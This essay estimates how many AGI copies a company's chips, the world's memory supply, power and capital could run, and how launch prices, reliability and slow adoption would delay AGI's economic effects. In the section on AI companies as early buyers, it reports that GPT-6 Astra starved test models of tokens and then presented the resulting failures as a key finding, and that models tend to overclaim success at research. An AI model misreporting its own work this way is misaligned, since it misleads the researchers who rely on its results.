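A company that had just trained an AGI would already own or rent a lot of chips, and it could use them to run copies. Training takes about three times as much calculation per token as running a model, because the chips also have to work out how to adjust each parameter. So if a company trains a model on D tokens in T seconds, and each copy writes s tokens a second, the same chips could run about

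copies = 3 × D / (T × s)

A cluster that trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) could then run about a million copies of it, if each copy writes 10 tokens a second. This number doesn't depend on the model's size, because a bigger model needs a bigger cluster to train it in the same time.

*Counting AGIs* quotes a similar prediction from Dario Amodei, who expected a training cluster of about 2027 to be able to run millions of copies of an AI model, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

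The sum counts only the tokens that a copy writes. Reading new text takes calculation too, and agents read a lot:

| New tokens read for each token written | Copies the cluster could run |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,040,000 |
| 8 | 116,000 |
| 25 | 40,000 |
| 128 | 8,000 |

Caching would raise the lower figures a great deal, since most of what agents read is text they have already read. But the chips would then need enough memory to hold the cache. An estimate of the number of copies could easily be wrong by a factor of ten if it doesn't account for how much they read.

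AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI on 6% of its compute. Each copy would think at 50 times human speed, or 500 words a second. Together they would produce 500 million words a second, roughly the number of tokens per second that all the Blackwell chips of late 2025 could generate with the longest prompts. The forecast assumes chips designed only for inference and large gains in algorithms. Without those gains, 6% of one company's compute would probably be far too little.

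Estimates for real companies vary just as much. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* gives a main estimate of 7 million workers. If each worker instead needed as much computing power as a human brain, at 10^15 calculations a second, the number would be about 100,000. At 10^18, the top of Restrepo's range for the brain, it would be 100.

### How many agents the memory could run

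Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, start from memory, because the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many AI chips the industry can make. Their estimate has three steps:

1. They add up the HBM that manufacturers are likely to ship from 2025 through 2027.
2. They convert it into the number of GB300-equivalent chips that it could supply.
3. They multiply that number by how many agents one such chip can run at once.

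A GB300 has about 288 GB of HBM, so a million of them need about 288 million GB. The number of agents per chip depends on the model, which accounts for most of the uncertainty. With today's most capable models, Li's full report gives 33 to 171 million agents, the range cited in the first section. With the efficient open model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same memory could run about 1.9 billion, which Epoch AI treats as the upper bound.

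An agent here means one model session running all the time. The count doesn't measure whether the agent can do a job. It is also based on all the hardware being used. Epoch AI's memory data cover chips that manufacturers have shipped, and some of those chips wait months for a data centre or never reach one. Older chips also wear out.

The frontier figure is the better guide for AGI, since the first AGI would probably be at least as demanding as today's best models. If AGI needed ten times as much memory per agent, the range would fall to 3–17 million agents. That would still be a large workforce, but much smaller than the roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

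### From copies to workers

An AI agent can work all 168 hours of a week, while a full-time employee works about 40. Counting only hours, one agent does the work of 4.2 employees, so Li and Bye equate 33–171 million agents with 140–700 million full-time employees. Their 1.9 billion cheaper agents would equal 8 billion full-time employees.

Speed can change the answer much more. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that global compute can support only 6.8 million digital employees, but that they can produce as much code and documents as 68 to 680 million people because they write 10 to 100 times faster. The blog expects no such advantage in work that involves clicking through ordinary desktop software. The best agent at the time completed about the same share of these tasks as people did (72.7% against 72.4%), and agents needed 1.4 to 2.7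 times as many steps.

Some of this speed comes from running fewer copies at once. O'Reilly's *This Week in AI* describes a mode of GPT-5.6 Sol that writes about 750 tokens a second, roughly 14 times its normal pace, on special hardware. On ordinary chips, a provider can serve each user faster only by sharing each chip among fewer users. Multiplying the largest possible number of copies by the highest speed would therefore count some capacity twice.

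Reliability also affects how many employees the agents are worth. If 33 million agents work nonstop and half of their output is usable, they are worth about 690 million employees at ten times human speed, or about 35 million at half human speed. Both estimates assume that employers can identify the usable half at no cost. In Epoch AI's November test, none of the six models met the standard for an employee.

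Additional workers may also be less useful than the first ones. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that millions of virtual researchers could still be held up because some work can't happen in parallel. A million copies can read a million papers at once, but they have to wait for the first stage of an experiment to finish before starting the second. This limits research and large projects much more than tasks like answering customers' letters, where each letter is separate.

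### Memory

Epoch AI estimates that HBM accounted for 63% of AI chips' component costs in May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024. Newer chips also use more of it. In *Scaling the Memory Wall*, SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia's Rubin Ultra to carry 1 TB per chip, about three and a half times as much as a GB300. The same supply of memory would then be enough for far fewer chips, though each could run more agents.

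The memory shortage seems likely to last. Tom's Hardware reports that Micron expects it to get worse in 2027 and 2028. Wccftech's *Agentic AI Pushes CPUs to Pack 400 GB of Memory* reports that Samsung also expects 2027 to be worse than 2026, because the factories now being built have yet to start production. Both companies profit from high prices and so have some reason to overstate the shortage, but new factories take years to build.

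Agents also need ordinary processors to run their tools, and those processors need their own memory. Wccftech reports that data centres used to have eight AI chips for every ordinary processor and now have four, and that the ratio may approach one to one. AI chips and the processors that support them increasingly compete for capacity at the same factories.

Contrary Research's *Is the memory shortage intentional?* quotes a South Korean presidential adviser who said in October 2025 that OpenAI was seeking to order 900,000 wafers (the discs from which manufacturers cut chips) in 2029. It is unclear whether this widely reported figure is monthly or annual. Samsung and SK Hynix could together make about 1.3 million wafers a month in early 2026, so OpenAI wanted the equivalent of nearly 70% of their capacity if the adviser meant 900,000 a month, but about 6% if he meant 900,000 in the year.

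The early growth of AI benefited from existing manufacturing capacity. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) notes that before ChatGPT, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for games, and could switch some of that production to AI. A manufacturer can make such a switch quickly, but only once. The essay says the supply of AI computing has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, while Epoch AI's figure of 3.3-fold a year would give a little over 200-fold by mid-2026. On either figure, growth will probably slow once it has to wait for new memory factories.

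### Power

In January 2026, the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice as much power as New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year and chips became 40% more energy-efficient each year, power demand would grow about 1.8-fold a year and reach roughly 100 gigawatts by the start of 2030.

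That is a lot compared with official projections. Firstpost cites the International Energy Agency's base case, in which all the world's data centres, including those not used for AI, consume 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts. So either the projection is too low or AI computing will grow more slowly than 2.5-fold a year. The agency also warns that slow grid connections and equipment shortages can delay projects, in which case a company could have chips it cannot switch on.

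Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that growth can continue on trend until 2030, but lists shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons it might not.

A power shortage would limit the number of agents less than the number of chips, because a company could replace old chips with more efficient ones and run more agents on the same power. Artificial Analysis's benchmark measures how many agents a system can serve per megawatt. It replays recorded coding sessions, with an average of about 27,000 tokens per request, and adds agents until the system can't serve them all quickly enough. NVIDIA says its GB300 systems served up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200 when running DeepSeek V4 Pro.

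This is the manufacturer's report of its best result, and it is much higher than Epoch AI's index suggests. The index gives an eightfold gain per chip, and the gain per watt is smaller because a GB300 uses more power than an H200. But even a fivefold gain per watt would let a data centre with a fixed power supply run five times as many agents after replacing its H200s. The operator would still have to get the new chips, which depends on the supply of memory.

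### Money

Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. At that price, going from 10 to 100 gigawatts would require about $3.4 trillion in building costs.

The largest buyers are already spending almost all the cash their operations generate. Epoch AI reports that capital spending by the biggest cloud companies has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4. In June 2026, it found that spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. To keep increasing their spending, they would then have to borrow, sell shares or draw down their savings.

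This makes the buildout depend more on whether lenders and investors expect AI to be profitable, but it doesn't mean that the money is about to run out. Companies often borrow to build things that will earn money for years, and Epoch AI concluded in an August case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

Li and Bye estimate that if the leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach an annual rate of about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. They also estimate that if developers used only 20% of the projected hardware to serve paying customers, at today's prices, revenue would be between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion. The industry is therefore building for faster growth than it has had so far, which Li and Bye say could produce a glut of AI agents.

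A reader, Duane McMullen, objected that Li and Bye's estimate makes a big assumption by using today's prices, when prices halve every quarter. If prices fell that fast for a year, the same work would bring in only about $160 billion to $330 billion. The estimate is more reliable as a measure of how much AI work the chips could do than of what customers would pay for it.

An investment slump could cause a shortage later. If investors lost patience and cancelled their orders during a glut in 2028, and developers then reached AGI in 2030, demand would rise much faster than manufacturers could restart construction, and the shortage would be severe.

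### What prices and quotas show

When Dwarkesh Patel estimated that an H100 that could do an engineer's job would rent for $29 an hour, H100s rented for only about $2. Buyers were evidently not yet paying AGI prices for chips, and rents should have been higher if chips were extremely scarce.

Token prices don't point to a severe shortage either. Output from OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models got 20% cheaper between September and November 2026. Google plans to double two Gemini prices, but that may just be the end of an introductory offer.

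Rationing, however, is some evidence of a shortage. Anthropic reduced customers' quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to use Claude at other times, which Epoch AI interprets as an effort to manage demand. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, so a provider that runs short of chips can't simply charge them more for each request. It can cut their allowance instead, and a price index doesn't capture that kind of shortage. But peak-hour limits are weak evidence of a general shortage, because a provider that is short of capacity at peak hours may have plenty to spare at other times.

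AI companies' own use may be adding to the demand for computing capacity. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. At that rate it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so growth must slow down soon. Meanwhile, the researchers are using capacity that the company could otherwise sell.

A company with an AGI could get more chips without waiting for new factories, by renting those that others already use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests that much of the compute that frontier labs don't use goes to smaller developers, open models, image and video generation, and the systems that recommend products and posts. A company whose AGI earned $50 an hour could outbid most of these users. If it started with a tenth of the world's chips and eventually rented all the others,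 it could run ten times as many copies. If it relied only on new chips, and its supply grew 2.5-fold a year, the same increase would take two and a half years.

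## Which uses would pay the early price and what else slows economic effects

An employer will pay $1,000 for an hour of AI work if that hour is worth more than $1,000 to them, even if the average worker earns a small fraction of that. Some employers would therefore buy AGI work as soon as it was available, at a price far above the average wage, and more would buy it as the price fell.

### How the affordable share grows

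Take an invented economy with five kinds of cognitive work, and assume that employers pay exactly what each hour is worth to them:

| Kind of work | Worth per hour | Share of all hours | Share of the wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top specialists and researchers | $1,000 | 0.5% | 7% |
| Senior professionals | $250 | 5% | 18% |
| Other professionals | $100 | 25% | 36% |
| Most office work | $50 | 45% | 32% |
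| Data entry and simple support | $20 | 24.5% | 7% |

The average hour here is worth about $70. Now suppose that an AGI can do all of this work as well as people, at one price per hour:

| Price of an AGI hour | Hours for which the AGI costs no more than a person | Most that employers could save, as a share of the wage bill |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.5% | 0% |
| $250 | 5.5% | 5% |
| $100 | 30.5% | 17% |
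| $50 | 75.5% | 39% |
| $20 | 100% | 71% |

At $1,000 an hour, AGI would be affordable for only a few specialist and research jobs, but at $50 it would be affordable for three-quarters of all hours worked. If the price fell tenfold a year, it would drop from $1,000 to $50 in 16 months, and the affordable share of hours would more than double in the last four months. If the price only halved each year, the same drop would take over four years.

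The savings lag behind the affordable share, because an employer who replaces $50 work with a $50 AI gains nothing.

The cost of AI work also varies by task. In METR's tests, o3 cost nearly nine times as much per hour on tasks at the limit of its ability as on the tasks it did most cheaply. An AGI that cost $1,000 an hour on average might do some ordinary tasks for about $100 an hour from the start.

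A wage can also understate what an hour of work is worth. A security engineer on $150 an hour may prevent a million-dollar theft. But an employer that could easily hire another engineer wouldn't pay more than $150 an hour for an AI to do the same work. Employers would pay more than the wage only when people are scarce or slow.

The analyst firm SemiAnalysis has tried to list the fields where the best models are most valuable. Its new benchmark, described in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), has 206 tasks from 11 fields: chip design, hardware design, materials science, biology, cybersecurity, software engineering, finance, quantitative trading, law, alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) and AI research. The firm deliberately left out government and real estate. The paper also says that the price of Claude Fable 5.2 is already too high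 to justify for many tasks.

This list is the firm's judgement, not a record of what customers bought. AI also can't yet do most of this work. The two highest scores were 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Fable 5.2. Safety filters lowered both scores by blocking some of the work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, but the tasks are also very hard. Until AI improves, which work it takes over first may depend more on what it can do than on what the work is worth.

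### Paying for speed

A person who needs 100 hours for a job takes two and a half working weeks, or about 17 calendar days. An AGI that worked at human speed but never stopped would take about four. If the job is holding up a product launch, and the company loses $10,000 in sales for every day of delay, finishing 13 days sooner is worth about $130,000. The company could then pay up to $1,300 an hour more for the AGI than for the person.

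Speed is worth that premium only if everything else is ready. If the company still has to wait a month for a safety certificate, it gains nothing from finishing the job early. It might also be able to hire three people to work in shifts for far less than an extra $1,300 an hour. Speed is therefore most valuable for urgent work that is hard to divide or hand over, such as stopping an attack on a computer network.

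Customers can already buy speed. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi writes that Fable 5.2 runs 2.5 times faster for double the price, and considers this a very good deal. GPT-6 Astra's fast mode also doubles the price but only doubles the speed, according to Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Suppose a job on Fable 5.2 takes five hours and costs $40 at normal speed. In fast mode it takes two hours and costs $80, so the customer pays about $13 for each hour saved. That is cheap if an engineer has to wait for the answer, but a waste of money if the job runs overnight.

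### AI companies as early buyers

AI research is probably among the first uses worth paying for, which seriously weakens the argument that a high price would delay AGI's effects. The developer could already be using its AGI to build the next one while ordinary offices waited for the price to fall.

AGI work could be a good investment for an AI company even at $10,000 an hour. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at close to $40 billion a year, based on the third quarter of 2026. Finding a way to do the same work with 1% less compute would save about $400 million a year if the saving applied to all of that spending. That would pay for 40,000 hours of AGI work, the equivalent of about 20 full-time researchers for a year. A team of 20 good researchers would have a reasonable chance of finding a 1% saving.

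The price would still limit how many AGI researchers a company could run. Suppose that Anthropic spent a tenth of its $40 billion on them. Its compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate, and if AGI also became ten times cheaper each year, the number of researchers it could afford would grow 40-fold a year:

| Price at launch | Full-time researchers at launch | After one year | After two years |
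|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 an hour | 2,000 | 80,000 | 3.2 million |
| $10,000 an hour | 200 | 8,000 | 320,000 |
| $1,000,000 an hour | 2 | 80 | 3,200 |

The last column is speculative because either trend could end and chips could run short. Going by the table, though, a price of $10,000 an hour would hold back AGI-driven research for perhaps a year. A much longer delay would require a launch price in the hundreds of thousands of dollars an hour or more, or a price that fell slowly after launch. Thousands of extra researchers would also need chips for their experiments, so how much they would speed up AI progress is a separate question.

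An AI company would also pay only what the compute cost, which at Anthropic's 2025 margin was 40% less than customers paid. But this discount disappears when its chips are fully booked, because using them for research then means giving up sales. The company could still rent plenty of chips from others, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

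By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using $600 or more of inference a day, about what a well-paid professional earns. But OpenAI's figures are self-reported, and they measure how much AI the researchers used rather than how much research it did for them. In June, Epoch AI proposed a new way to track the automation of AI research, modelled on O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what each occupation involves.

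In October 2026, Epoch AI published an article on whether AI can automate AI research yet, and its answer was "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Epoch had seen something similar when it asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other models. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Astra gave those models so few tokens that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A researcher who made that mistake would waste compute and might mislead colleagues.

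Some buyers might also pay the early price for research that makes AI safer, since SemiAnalysis's list includes alignment. But an AI company would have less commercial reason to pay for this than for efficiency research, because a 1% saving in compute directly cuts its costs and a better understanding of a model's motives doesn't. A government that wanted to make use of the delay might have to fund some of the safety research itself.

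### Whether cost is the limit now

Current AI systems fall short of AGI and cost much less than $1,000 an hour for many tasks. Most of the evidence suggests that their economic effects are limited because their work isn't good enough or people can't make use of it quickly enough, not because compute costs too much. If compute costs were the limit, employers would be turning down good, usable AI work because it was too expensive.

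#### Tests on real work

In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong and colleagues graded the results by the standards they would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average, but a person would have had to revise or reject the output of every task. The models were better at well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at those requiring judgement. Fable 5.1, for example, produced a cluttered chart when asked for one in Epoch's style, despite having many examples to copy.

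The models may have met the easier criteria, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to replacing an employee. But Fable 5.1 can usually do a basic chart-making task acceptably in one try, so Hong and colleagues dropped that task from the test, and the institute now partly automates that step. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested newer models in November, and none met the employee standard either.

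The tests are small, and a research institute's work isn't typical of the economy, but other tests give similar results. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, runs the Remote Labor Index, in which human judges compare AI's work on paid freelance projects with a professional's. According to its *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index began, so performance is improving fast, though the newer models also had better supporting software. Many of the failures had problems that a lower price would not have fixed. A reader of Hong and colleagues' article, citing earlier results from the index, noted that 45.6% of failures were below professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed.

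Even if each AI attempt is cheap, finished work can be expensive when a person has to check every attempt. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test built from thousands of emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 had the best results, at just over $31 per task, but it met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. If a person could do such a task in 40 hours at $50 an hour, the work would cost $2,000. At a 3% success rate, the AI would need about 33 attempts, which would cost roughly $1,000. An hour of human checking per attempt would add about $1,700, for a total of $2,700. With free compute, the AI would be slightly cheaper than the person, but only if its attempts were independent, which they probably wouldn't be.

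Poor quality can partly be a cost problem, because models often do better with more compute. A system that failed at $31 might have succeeded at $3,000. But extra compute probably wouldn't help much with some of the failures above. For example, a model that mistakes its own setup error for a discovery could just as easily use the extra compute to support that conclusion.

Some experienced users are more impressed. According to thezvi, Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, considers Fable 5.2 almost AGI or "jagged AGI", meaning far better at some things than at others. Anthropic also says the model solved two open problems in theoretical physics. These claims are compatible with the test results, because a system that excels at one essential part of a job can still fail at another, and employers need it to do all of them acceptably.

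#### From code to software that people use

Programming is where AI use is most advanced, so it is the best place to look for large effects on output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who began using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

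| What the researchers counted | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Developers wrote 17 times as much code but released only 30% more software. Some of the extra code was probably unnecessary, since lines of code are a poor measure of useful work. But the gains shrink at every later stage, and Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work people still have to do to review the code and prepare it for release.

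They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one does very little to make up for a lack of the other. As a simplified example, take a single stage in which code and human review matter equally:

output = (½ × A^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

A is the amount of AI-written code and H is the amount of human review, both starting at 1. With H unchanged, doubling A raises output by 21%. A tenfold increase in A raises output by 26%, and so does an unlimited increase. Cheaper compute increases A, so in this model it soon stops raising output. For output to keep growing, AI would have to take over some of the reviewing or write code that needs less of it.

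The researchers then looked at four places where people get software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, although the increase was small in one place and close to zero in another. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four places. Either many of the new apps are poor, or people take time to find good ones.

This evidence isn't conclusive. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have started just before a busier period, although Demirer and colleagues found no sign of that in the weeks before adoption. Their data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which may account for much of the benefit. A randomised trial they cite found that agentic tools made experienced developers 19% slower, while other studies found gains of 35–40%.

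#### Use across the economy

Many people use AI at work despite these problems. In a survey of 1,106 employed Americans by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, published in August 2026, one in five said AI now does work that they once gave to a colleague or contractor. That work could be a whole project or a few paragraphs of translation, so the figure is weak evidence of how many jobs AI has replaced.

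Much of AI's visible effect on the US economy so far has come from building data centres. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US output in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimates that official statistics understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they leave out most of the income Nvidia generates in the country. Correcting this would make the boom in chip sales look larger, but it wouldn't show that the companies using the chips had become more productive.

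#### Where the bill does limit use

Compute costs matter enough to the heaviest users that Apple reportedly limits some engineers to $300 of tokens a day. That is about a third of what an engineer on $120 an hour costs for an eight-hour day.

More often, people respond to cost by choosing a cheaper model. thezvi writes that Fable 5.2 won't be noticeably better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and that Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 at medium effort for most tasks and still cheaper models for simple, high-volume work.

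An early AGI would face the same competition. Suppose a professional costs $100 an hour, and an ordinary AI assistant costing $5 an hour lets that person do twice as much. An hour's worth of the original work now costs $52.50. An equally capable AGI would have to cost less than that per hour to replace the pair, compared with less than $100 to replace the person working alone. This lower threshold would delay replacement by about three months if AGI prices fell tenfold a year. If prices halved each year, the delay would be 11 months, and the assistant would probably improve in the meantime.

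### Delays that overlap

Suppose that an insurance company could use AGI to handle claims, which is work worth $100 an hour. If the AGI starts at $10,000 an hour and gets ten times cheaper each year, the company waits two years for the price. Suppose that it also needs five years to connect its records, reorganise the department and satisfy its regulator. The total depends on how much of that work can happen while AGI is still expensive:

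| Adoption work done during the two-year cost delay | Total delay | How much the high price added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 years | 2 years |
| 1 year's worth | 6 years | 1 year |
| 2 years' worth | 5 years | Nothing |

In the last case, free compute wouldn't have brought the effects forward at all. But if the price fell only 1.67-fold a year, the cost delay would be nine years, and even a company that used the wait to reorganise would be ready four years before the price was low enough.

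Some preparation can start before AGI is affordable. An insurer can digitise its records and test new procedures with today's cheaper models, and a regulator can write rules about automated decisions. But few companies would redesign a department around a system they couldn't afford to run, and an insurer's staff can't learn the system's typical mistakes until they have used it on many real claims. Companies that expect prices to fall quickly have more reason to start early, so the overlap between preparation and the wait for lower prices is probably larger when that wait is short.

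Delays from poor reliability may overlap less with the wait for lower prices, because the price of a later, more reliable version would have to fall from its own launch level. The overlap is greater if developers can make the original system reliable without raising its cost.

AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote by a Princeton researcher, argues that factors other than capability affect whether organisations can deploy AI, and that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. On this view, slow adoption would usually delay economic effects for longer than compute costs would. The speaker makes an exception for a future break in the trend, such as AI that improves itself. Improving AI is the kind of work for which AI companies would be most willing to pay the early price, and they would have little reorganising to do first.

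The importance of compute costs therefore varies widely between kinds of work. Take the same AGI, which starts at $10,000 an hour and gets ten times cheaper each year, with invented adoption delays:

| Work | Worth per hour | Cost delay | Adoption delay | Total with full overlap | Total with no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research at the developer | $10,000 | None | 0.5 years | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |
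| Online translation | $30 | 2.5 years | 0.5 years | 2.5 years | 3 years |
| Hospital administration | $50 | 2.3 years | 8 years | 8 years | 10.3 years |

With full overlap, the high price protects only the translators. AI researchers get AGI almost immediately because their work is valuable enough to justify the price, while hospital administrators would have had eight years regardless of the price. A high launch price gives the most extra time to people whose work is cheap and whose customers could switch to AI quickly.
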